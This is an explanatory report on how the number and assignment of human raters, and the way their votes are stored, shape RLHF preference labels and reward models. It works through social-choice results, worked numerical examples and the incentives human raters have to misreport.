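# How the number and assignment of human raters shape preference labels

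## From human comparisons to training labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of several responses is better. After its first round of training, on large amounts of text, a model just continues whatever text it receives. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, but a person can usually tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places the method among several later stages of training. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, while newer methods train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI models now make some of the comparisons too, and Lambert says the balance between human and machine judgments in the latest systems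 is unknown.

In this report, a rater is a person who judges model responses, also called an annotator, labeler or evaluator. The collector is the developer, contractor or platform that recruits raters, decides who judges what, and processes the answers. Several steps separate a rater's judgment from the finished model, and the collector makes choices at most of them.

### One comparison from start to finish

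MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, includes two responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors. The other is 53 words long and opens by calling the choice a matter of personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate how raters disagree about length.

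Four raters judged each pair in MultiPref. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose five people judged this pair, and three preferred the long response while two preferred the short one. These five people are the panel for this comparison. They come from the rater pool, which is everyone the collector recruited for the dataset. The assignment is the rule that sent this comparison to them. The collector then turns their five votes into a label, most simply by recording that the long response won.

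Developers train a reward model on thousands of such labels. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single score for any prompt and response. The language model being trained then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards responses that score higher. The raters never saw these new responses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

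*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares RLHF to an election. In a textbook election, a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate. In RLHF, each rater judges a small share of the responses, few raters judge each response, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which responses. The reward model trained on their judgments must also score responses that no rater saw.

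The link between votes and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, d = s(A) − s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Turned round, this gives the gap that matches any observed split:

d = ln( P / (1 − P) )

For the necklace panel, P is 0.6, so the gap d is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and an 80/20 split gives 1.39. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change P, because P depends only on the gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also interpret the gap as the log odds that a human rater will prefer one response to the other.

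A 60/40 split can arise when every rater leans slightly towards the long response and answers differently on different days, or when three in five raters firmly want the long response and the rest firmly want the short one. The formula gives 0.41 in both cases. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, point out that RLHF methods assume human answers reflect a single true reward with some random noise. When raters want different things, training still combines their views, but by an unstated rule that is hard to inspect.

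### Pool size, panel size, workload and total labels

"How many people judged the data?" is an ambiguous question, because four numbers could answer it or seem to:

- pool size: how many people judged anything at all
- panel size: how many people judged one particular comparison
- comparisons per rater: how much of the work one person did
- total labels: how many labels the finished dataset contains

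The number of raters in a project, the number who label each item and the total number of labels can differ by orders of magnitude. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, but most comparisons had only one labeller. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, fewer than 20 raters produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, which comes to around 100,000 labels, or several thousand per person. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people on just 15 examples.

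Rankings can inflate the number of comparisons further. Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. These comparisons were so correlated that when the team shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data.

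If every panel has the same size, one identity ties the numbers together. Comparisons times panel size equals pool size times comparisons per rater, and both products equal the number of judgments the collector pays for. Take a budget of 1,000 judgments and a pool of 50 raters who share the work equally:

| | Panel of one | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Different comparisons covered | 1,000 | 200 |
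| Comparisons per rater | 20 | 20 |
| Total labels, one per comparison | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total labels, every vote kept | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Splits the collector can observe | 1–0 only | 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 |

Both columns require the same amount of work from raters and cost the same, but a panel of one covers 800 more comparisons than a panel of five. For the necklace prompt, a panel of one would have recorded a win for either the long or the short response, depending on who got the task, with no sign that people disagree. A panel of five can reveal the disagreement but gives only a rough estimate of its size. If the population splits 60/40, the share in a random panel of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds.

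Single votes are still informative in aggregate. If the dataset contains many comparisons like this one, and a randomly chosen rater judges each, about 60% of the labels will favour the longer response and the reward model can learn roughly the right gap from the whole set. A fixed annotation budget can therefore reasonably go towards labelling more examples or collecting more labels per example. For a budget of 12,000 annotations, *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares labelling 12,000 examples once with labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote on each.

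### Three ways to store a panel's votes

The collector can keep every vote as its own data point. The necklace comparison then enters the training data five times, three times with the long response as winner and twice with the short. Training a reward model means minimising a loss, and each recorded preference adds −ln P to it, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded winner. Writing P for the long response, the five votes together contribute

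−3 ln P − 2 ln(1 − P)

which is smallest at P = 0.6, the gap of 0.41 again.

A soft label instead stores the share of votes for each response: 0.6 for the long one and 0.4 for the short one. The loss is the expression above divided by five, so the best gap is the same. However, a comparison with five separate votes counts five times as much as a comparison with one, while two soft labels count equally. A soft label also doesn't record how many people voted or who they were, so nobody can tell later whether a share of 0.6 came from five people or five hundred, or whether the same two raters dissent every time. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats the soft label as an estimate of the true probability that people prefer one response, and notes that a threshold turns it back into a plain winner. The share cannot be recovered from the winner alone.

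A majority label keeps only the winner. The loss is now −ln P, which keeps falling as P approaches 1, so training on this comparison alone would push the two scores apart indefinitely. Other comparisons and short training runs limit the gap. A unanimous panel would have produced the same label, and across many panels decided by majority vote, the share of recorded wins is higher than the 60% of people who hold the view.

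Labels also depend on smaller, earlier decisions about what counts as a vote. MultiPref raters could call a response clearly better or slightly better, or declare a tie. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), "clearly" and "slightly" each count as one vote, and a tie gives half a vote to each side. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which also works with soft labels, describes leaving tied annotations out. Suppose two of four raters prefer the long response, one prefers the short response and one declares a tie. The half-vote rule gives the long response a 62.5% share and a score gap of 0.51, while dropping the tie gives 66.7% and a gap of 0.69 from the same ratings.

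According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), the single hard label is the more common choice, sometimes with extra weight for raters the collector considers reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models once on majority labels and once on all the individual votes. They then measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, using 500 held-out comparisons per dataset. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the average was 0.79 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.67 for the model trained on individual votes. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. The differences were in the same direction but smaller for HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with three to five raters per pair.

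Keeping the votes made the reward model's predictions less confident, but the model still distinguished poorly between contested and settled comparisons. Under both treatments, Zhang and colleagues found similar score gaps for pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. Part of the difficulty is that each response gets a single score, so a gap near zero could mean either that nobody cares which response they get or that half the population strongly prefers each one.

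### What the raters are for

Whether "0.6" or "the long response won" is the better record depends on why the collector asked the raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may have and argues that developers seldom say which one they intend.

In the first role, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every case, and should answer as the designers would. A label is distorted when it differs from the designers' verdict, and the designers are free to overrule it. It is therefore good practice to choose raters who agree with the designers and to test them against answers the designers wrote. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category, and Ouyang and colleagues say fairly plainly that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences as researchers. A majority label is usually enough, because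 the target is one set of preferences and disagreement can be treated as noise.

Under the second role, evidence, raters tell the designers something they do not already know, and the right choice of raters depends on what that is. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, a label is distorted when it is false, so the collector should look for expertise. Agreement with the designers is not a merit in itself, and selecting for it may exclude people who could have corrected them. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the labels should record a distribution of opinion, so the pool should resemble the community. Coyne considers a binary label inappropriate in this case. If the community is split 60/40, even an honest majority label would misrepresent its opinion.

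In the third role, raters have authority because they represent the population who will live with the system. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it mistaken. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative group and that the designers have accepted, at least implicitly, that the group's decisions bind them. Labels are then distorted by procedures that remove the independence on which the raters' authority rests, such as screening raters for agreement with the designers, coaching them with worked examples and overriding them when they deviate. Even if a screened panel voted exactly as the public would have, its label would lack authority. Coyne is less definite about how to combine the votes. Majority rule is the usual default, partly because people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but a group that loses on every comparison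 has little reason to expect that.

Coyne argues that raters can have authority of their own even though the designers write the questions, choose the aggregation rule and hold them to account, because a developer could keep its distance from its raters, as governments do from the independent agencies they set up. That seems right, but the claim then depends on whether the collector actually keeps its distance. Coyne also warns that a developer that keeps control of the results can still advertise its raters as independent experts or public representatives, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

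Instructions do much to determine whether raters give their own views or apply someone else's standard, as an earlier experiment on hate speech shows. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation. They split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20 for raters asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful and 0.78 for raters given detailed guidelines. The third group was asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition, and its agreement was no better than the first group's, at 0.15.

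High agreement can therefore mean that the raters have learned a rulebook, and it is weak evidence that they or the public share the view it contains. Under extension, disagreement is a sign of a careless rater or an unclear guideline, and the collector should fix the problem. Under authority, disagreement reflects a divided population, and training raters to agree changes the result.

For the gold and silver necklaces, Coyne's scheme would probably favour extension, perhaps mixed with evidence about what users like, because answer length is a matter of style and the developer has a legitimate interest in its own product's style. If the designers preferred the 356-word answer, the two raters who wanted the 53-word one would have little ground for complaint. Coyne assigns the authority role to questions such as whether a model should take a stance on who won a contested election or decline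 to answer. On a question like that, the same 3–2 vote from a panel screened for agreement with the developer would be a faulty label, whichever side had the majority.

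## How panel size changes the label when raters answer honestly

Suppose 60% of a large population prefer the long necklace answer, and a collector draws a panel from that population at random. Even if everyone answers honestly, the panel can favour the short answer because small samples vary. How often this happens depends on the panel's size.

### From a 60/40 population to a recorded winner

A panel of five returns the long answer if three, four or five of its members prefer it. Ten different trios can form a 3–2 majority, each with probability 0.6³ × 0.4², so a 3–2 win has probability 0.346. A 4–1 win adds 0.259 and a 5–0 win adds 0.078, for a total of 0.683. In general, if a share p of the population holds the majority view, the chance that an odd panel of n returns that view is

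M(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. The table gives M(n) for a 60/40 and an 80/20 population. It also gives the score gap that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from majority labels on many comparisons with that split.

| Panel size | 60/40: majority view wins | 60/40: score gap | 80/20: majority view wins | 80/20: score gap |
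|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 2.79 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 3.91 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 0.9996 | 7.90 |

A panel of 25 picks the less popular answer only 15% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rater. But its labels make it look as if 85% of people prefer the long answer, when only 60% do. The log-odds of preferring the long answer are 0.41 in the population, and the panel's labels imply a value more than four times as large.

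A panel must be large to return the majority view reliably on a close question. To do so 95% of the time, a collector needs about 65 raters per comparison when the population splits 60/40 and about 1,700 when it splits 52/48. Going from an odd number of raters to the next even number doesn't help if a coin flip settles ties. A panel of four is exactly as likely as a panel of three to return the majority view, because the fourth vote turns correct 2–1 results into ties as often as it does wrong ones.

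### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

The Condorcet jury theorem describes when large panels help. Suppose one response is correct, and each rater independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. As the panel grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1. If each rater's probability is below one half, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces the idea of votes as noisy estimates of a truth to Condorcet's work of 1785.

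For a question such as whether a medication dose is correct, the 60/40 columns above therefore show how often the label is right. With 25 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the label is right 85% of the time. The larger score gap is not a distortion here, because the collector wants to know which answer is correct, not how many raters got it wrong.

The gain from a larger panel depends on the raters making separate mistakes. Suppose every rater gets the same 60% of the questions right, and a confident tone misleads all of them on the other 40%. A panel of any size is then 60% accurate, the same as a single rater. Condorcet's model also gives every pair of responses the same probability of a correct vote. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) criticises this assumption for ignoring how strongly people prefer one option. Raters presumably make fewer mistakes when one response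 is much better than the other.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that this picture doesn't fit AI alignment, where people can legitimately disagree because their values or priorities differ. In that case the binomial sum is the same, but the increase from 0.60 to 0.85 misrepresents what people want.

That error carries over into the trained model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting model. Under this objective, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives the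 long answer 60% of the time if the score gap is 0.41, and 85% of the time if the gap is 1.70. With β = 0.5, the figures are 69% and 97%. Lowering the penalty makes the model more one-sided in both cases, but it becomes much more one-sided with the inflated labels.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss the same 3–2 split in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. A model that always gives the majority's response ignores the other two raters, and they suggest that producing the responses in a 60/40 ratio would be more balanced. A developer that only wants the more popular answer, for instance to set a house style, doesn't need that balance and benefits from a large panel, which identifies the popular answer more reliably.

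### What a model learns from all votes and from majority labels

A reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons, some nearly unanimous and some close to even. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) worked out how majority labels affect a model trained on such a mix. They studied classification with two possible labels, such as deciding which of two bird species a photo shows. The mathematics also applies to comparisons between responses if the reward model scores each response as a weighted sum of features.

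In the model, each of N comparisons has a list of features x, such as the differences in length and politeness between two responses. The score gap between the responses is θ·x, where θ is a list of weights. Each of n raters votes independently, and the probability of choosing a given response depends on the gap. In the simplest version, this probability is the same for every rater and is given by the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

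Cheng and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the weights θ. One fits a logistic regression to all N × n individual votes, and the other fits it to the N majority labels. They measure error in the direction of θ, which determines which response ranks higher, and error in its length, which determines how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1. An estimate with the right direction but the wrong length ranks responses correctly but gives the wrong probabilities.

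The results below hold when N is large and the features follow a normal distribution. They show how each quantity changes with the panel size n and leave out constant factors.

| | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of fitted weights relative to true weights, correct model | 1 | about √n |
| Length of fitted weights relative to true weights, wrong model | stays constant | about √n |
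| Variance of the direction, correct model | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Variance of the direction, wrong model | stays constant | 1/√n |

The √n inflation is the binomial effect from the first table, applied across a whole dataset. A regression on majority labels fits the probability that a majority of n people will choose a response, so the model is calibrated to panels, although the developer wanted the probability that a single person would choose it. With panels of 25, the model's weight vector is roughly five times too long, up to a constant factor.

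Majority labels also discard information about direction. A label adds information to the regression only if either outcome was plausible. With a large panel of n raters, the majority is almost certain unless the score gap is within about 1/√n of zero, so only about one comparison in √n is informative. Compared with single raters, panels of 25 cut the variance of the estimated direction about 25-fold if the collector keeps every vote, and about five-fold if it keeps only the majority label.

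The collector loses less by keeping only the majority labels when more of the comparisons are close. When most are nearly coin flips, majority labels do almost as well as all the votes, because averaging removes a lot of noise. In very easy datasets, larger panels can make the direction less stable, because the majority labels become almost perfectly predictable from the features and a logistic regression has no stable solution on such data.

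The "wrong model" rows show why majority labels can be useful. If raters don't follow the logistic function, or if some are more consistent than others, the regression on all votes has an error from assuming the wrong curve. Adding comparisons averages this error out, but adding raters to the same comparison doesn't. Majority labels keep their 1/√n improvement whatever the curve, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that cleaning data by majority vote can be worthwhile when nobody can model the raters' uncertainty correctly.

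This defence has a large gap when applied to preference data. Raters in the model may differ in consistency, but they all share the same underlying weights, and each is more likely than not to choose the higher-scoring response. A rater who reliably prefers short answers when the others reliably prefer long ones breaks these assumptions. The robustness result therefore applies to disagreement caused by error, and does not support using majority labels to summarise differences in taste.

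Cheng and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the true weights from majority labels without knowing the panel size and the raters' voting curve. A 68% win rate for long answers could come from panels of five drawn from a 60/40 population or from single raters drawn from a 68/32 population. A published dataset that contains only winners and doesn't state the panel size is consistent with both.

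Keeping each individual vote, along with the rater's identity, can avoid part of the trade-off. In another version of the model, each rater has a reliability value, which is zero for those who answer at random and higher for those who are right more often. If a separate method can estimate these values accurately, a regression that uses them with all the votes regains the faster 1/n rate.

### Experiments with many labels per item

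Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on images, where datasets with dozens of labels per item exist. The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photos of two similar species, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, with 39 labels for each photo from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They fitted both kinds of regression for every panel size from 1 to 35 and repeated the experiment 100 times. Classification improved with larger panels under both methods, but keeping all the labels gave significantly better accuracy and calibration.

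CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels each. Labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and on the full dataset majority labels and the full set of votes performed about the same. The team then kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of labellers agreed and varied the panel size from 1 to 45. On these harder images, majority labels again improved less than the full set of votes as the panel grew. A collector whose comparisons are mostly unanimous therefore loses little by storing only the winner.

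A third experiment used all 60,000 images of the original CIFAR-10 and simulated labellers whose accuracy the team could adjust. Training on every label beat majority voting and two established methods, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, which estimate how reliable each labeller is. Dawid-Skene and GLAD had lower error than majority voting, and lower still when they passed on estimated probabilities instead of a single label. The simulation favoured training on every label because the team generated the labels from the same kind of model that it then fitted.

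*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports a similar advantage in calibration. Calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was 0.082 for majority votes and 0.019 for soft labels. It was also 0.019 for a method that gave the model the raters' distribution as a series of hard labels. When each item had few raters, methods of this kind predicted the raters' distribution better than soft labels did in all 12 tested combinations of method and panel size. A majority label therefore summarizes the votes poorly, but a soft label isn't always the best replacement when the panel is small.

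### How storage chooses the voting rule

With two responses, pooled votes and majority labels produce the same winner and differ only in the size of the gap. With three or more, they can produce different winners. Suppose five raters judge every pair among responses A, B and C. Three of them rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A.

| Comparison | Votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
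| A against B | 3–2 | A |
| A against C | 3–2 | A |
| B against C | 5–0 | B |

B wins 7 individual votes, A wins 6 and C wins 2. If the collector stores every vote, a Bradley-Terry model puts B first, 0.31 above A. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A. If the collector stores only majority labels, the same answers give A two wins, B one and C none, so the model puts A first.

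A property of the best-fitting scores explains this. When the loss is at its minimum, each response has as many recorded wins as the model predicts:

wins(i) = m × Σ P(i preferred to k), summed over the other responses k

where m is the number of records per pair. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more predicted wins, and therefore more recorded wins. As long as m is the same for every pair, ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by recorded wins.

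If each record is one person's vote, this ranking is the Borda count, which orders responses by the total number of individual votes they win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference learning follows the Borda count when the data mix people with different preferences. Xiao and colleagues proved that if each record is a majority label, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders responses by how many others they beat. In the example, the majority labels all fit the order A, B, C, so the gaps between their scores would keep growing for as long as training continued, but the order would stay the same.

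A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but the Borda count may not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that ordinary RLHF training inherits from Borda.

Whether choosing B counts as a failure depends on what the collector wants. Three raters put B second and two put it first, while two raters put A last. A collector looking for a response that nobody strongly dislikes might well prefer B. However, the Borda count measures how many other responses each rater places below B, not how strongly the rater feels, so adding or removing a weak alternative can change the result. Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their rankings.

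Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally large groups who judge summaries. One group strongly favours long summaries, another short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1.00 for medium ones. The Borda count still ranks medium first, because a randomly chosen rater prefers it to either alternative just over half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain more generally why Borda tends to give too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes. In their example, preference learning undervalues information about Pell Grants, a form of student financial aid, because only low-income students, who are a minority, care about it a great deal.

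### One rater per comparison

Most comparisons in InstructGPT had a single labeller, so the developer had no votes to combine. Xiao and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs. They prove that if the recorded choices contain a Condorcet winner (a response chosen over every other), reward modelling gives it the highest score. They also prove that if the choices form a complete and consistent ranking, reward modelling returns that ranking.

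When each pair gets only one vote, whoever wins the vote also wins the majority, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same order. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical defects. They call the property "largely incidental" because it comes from developers' reluctance to pay for a second vote on each pair.

The theorem preserves the majority among the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's majority when each pair has only one rater. Suppose the population prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 60 to 40, and the collector asks a separate random rater about each pair. All three raters agree with the population's majorities with probability 0.6³, or 22%. With probability 24%, their answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reward model then gives all three responses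 the same score.

| Raters per pair | All three majorities correct | A recorded as winner | B or C recorded as winner | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 32% | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| 25 | 61% | 72% | 15% | 13% |

With one rater per comparison, the labels are slightly more likely to produce a wrong winner than the right one, and the reward model will then rank that wrong winner first. Using majority labels reduces this risk, but only slowly as panels grow.

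How the collector assigns raters can also change the most likely winner. In the five-rater example above, if the collector picks one rater at random to rank A, B and C together, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%, and no cycle can occur. If the collector instead picks a rater at random separately for each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the results form a cycle the other 24% of the time.

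The theorem also assumes that each response to each prompt has its own score. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, so single votes on many similar comparisons act much like pooled votes. This should move the ranking back towards the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues' result is therefore most relevant to prompts that have little in common with the rest of the dataset.

### When the model cannot give every response its own score

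Ge and colleagues study models that score each response with a weighted sum of a limited set of features. Bradley-Terry training can make such a model score one response below another although every rater prefers the first. This can happen even when every rater ranks all the responses and each pair gets the same number of votes. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they too must score new responses using features shared with old ones.

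Their counterexample has three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. The majority ranks them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, while the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. The largest differences are between the three pairs of near-copies, and the model must put a substantial positive weight on the first of two features to fit the majority's ranking of those pairs. But c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c, and its advantage on the second is even smaller, so the fitted model ranks c above c′. This mistake adds almost nothing to the loss because the two responses are nearly identical.

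Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates this kind of example with between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. With 2,000, Bradley-Terry violated both the unanimous preference and the majority ranking in all thirty runs. A rule based on Copeland scores never violated the unanimous preference, because its design prevents this, and it stopped violating the majority ranking once there were 100 comparisons per pair. But the two methods' top responses were equally bad for the worse-off group, so respecting majorities didn't help the minority in this case.

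Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever the model can represent that ranking. They also prove that any method that uses only majority labels must sometimes overrule a unanimous panel when scores depend on a limited set of features. A restricted model may have to get some comparison wrong, and the majority label is the same for a 5–0 vote as for a 3–2 vote. Xiao and colleagues reach a more favourable result, that majority labels respect both majority and unanimous preferences, but they assume that raters rank all the responses and that the model can score each response freely.

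### Unequal numbers of votes

The results for the Borda count and the Copeland rule assume that every pair has the same number of records. In 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training can fail to return the majority ranking, using a counterexample in which some pairs have more comparisons than others. In the A, B and C example, this imbalance alone can change the order. With five votes on each pair, pooled training puts B ahead of A by 0.31. If the collector gathers more votes on A against B, that comparison gets more weight, even if the votes still split 60/40 for A. Ten votes on that pair, split 6–4, produce an exact tie. Fifteen votes, split 9–6, triple the comparison's original weight and put A ahead by 0.12.

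A similar effect occurs when some responses appear in more comparisons than others. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally large groups of raters and three responses. A random rater prefers the second response to the first 50.2% of the time, but prefers the first to the third 57% of the time and the second to the third only 52% of the time. Direct preference optimization ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, but reverses that order at 4%. Even unlimited data wouldn't help, because the ranking depends on which alternatives each response is compared with.

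They find the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They use the responses to estimate the preferences of three political groups, then rank the four possible answers, which range from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When alternatives are sampled equally, the Borda count ranks the third answer first, although it is each group's second or third choice. The average reward across people ranks "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer appears as an alternative can change the Borda count's winner.

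## What raters gain by misreporting or saving effort

The calculations so far assume that every rater answers honestly and takes the same care. But a rater may gain by answering falsely if they care about the result, or by guessing if they find the work tiring. These incentives depend on how the collector combines the answers, and can also depend on how many people the rater believes share the task.

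### Exaggerating to move an average

Panel size matters most directly when raters give numerical scores. Suppose they score a response from 0 to 10 and the collector takes the average. One rater thinks the right score is t and expects the other n − 1 raters to average m. If this rater reports r, the panel's average is (r + (n − 1)m) / n. Setting that equal to t gives the report that produces exactly the score the rater wants:

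r = nt − (n − 1)m

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 10, the rater's best report is the nearer end of the scale. The table shows a rater who wants an average of 5 and expects the others to average 6.

| Panel size | Best report | Average after this report | Average after an honest 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.80 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.83 |
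| 11 | 0 | 5.45 | 5.91 |

Each extra rater lowers the best report by one point until it reaches the bottom of the scale, so a rater who knows n knows how far to exaggerate. A rater who guesses n wrong can do worse than by reporting honestly. For example, a rater who reports 0, believing the panel has six members when it has only two, pulls the average down to 3. An honest 5 would have given 5.5, which is much closer to the target.

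Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three raters. One thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will each give it a 6. If this rater reports 3, the average is 5. Bringing the average down to 3 would require a report of −3, but the lowest possible score is 0. The rater therefore reports 0, and the average falls to 4, which is closer to 3.

If the other two raters want an average of 6 and expect the first to report 0, they can exaggerate too by each reporting 9, which brings the average back to 6. None of the three can now do better by changing only their own report, so the reports form a Nash equilibrium. The average ends up further from the 3 that the first rater wanted than if everyone had been honest.

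Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, describe all the equilibria of this kind for averages and weighted averages. They prove that at least one always exists when the collector takes the mean, and conclude that extreme exaggeration is inevitable in such games. Averages are still the usual way to combine numerical reports, partly because they are easy to explain. When the stakes are high, as in skating competitions, organisers often drop the most extreme scores and average the rest.

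### Why exaggeration doesn't move a median

If the collector takes the median, the scores 3, 6 and 6 give 6, and so do 0, 6 and 6. (The first version of the preprint misprints this median as 7. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the later version, corrects it.) The dissenting rater can't change the median when the other two scores are both 6. If the scores are 3, 6 and 8, the dissenting rater can change it only by reporting more than 6, which moves it further from 3. On a panel of any odd size, a rater whose preferred score is below the median can't lower the median by reporting an even lower score, and reporting a score above the median can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

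This argument holds only if the rater is less satisfied the further the median moves from their preferred score. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Li and colleagues cite Moulin's 1980 result that, for single-peaked preferences, the strategyproof rules are exactly the median and its generalisations, which add fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones.

Raters with other preferences can still gain by misreporting. A rater who wants the collector to either clearly reject or clearly accept a borderline response might like a median of 3 best, 10 second and 6 least. If the other two raters report 6 and 10, an honest 3 gives a median of 6, while a false 10 gives 10. This lie is risky unless the rater has good information about the other reports. According to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026), a voter on a panel of n must know at least (n + 1)/2 of the other reports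 to manipulate the median safely. On a panel of five, that is three of the other four.

### One comparison decided by majority

When raters compare two responses once and care only about the majority label, an honest vote is never worse for them than a false one. Suppose a rater on a panel of five wants the long necklace answer to win. If the other four vote 4–0 or 3–1, they have already decided the label. If they split 2–2, the rater gets the desired label only by voting for the long answer. On an even panel that settles ties with a coin flip, one vote can create or prevent a tie, and in either case the honest vote raises the chance that the rater's preferred answer wins.

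The rater doesn't need to know the panel size or guess how the others will vote. The panel size affects only the chance that their vote matters.

A soft label can bring back the incentive to misreport that averages create. Suppose one of five raters slightly prefers the long answer, thinks it should get 60% of the votes, and expects the other four to vote for it. An honest vote would bring its share to 100%, while a vote for the short answer would bring it to 80%, which is closer to what the rater wants.

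### Many labels in one reward model

Raters may care more about the model trained on all the labels than about any single label. In the earlier A, B, C example, three raters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. When the collector keeps every vote, B comes first with seven wins to A's six. A's supporters have already voted for A against both rivals, so they can help it further only by falsely voting for C over B.

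If one of them does this, A and B tie at six wins each. If two do and the third supporter stays honest, A has six wins, B five and C four. The Bradley-Terry model then puts A 0.27 above B, whereas honest votes would have put it 0.31 below. The two liars need to misreport only a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite, and lying doesn't hurt them as long as C stays behind.

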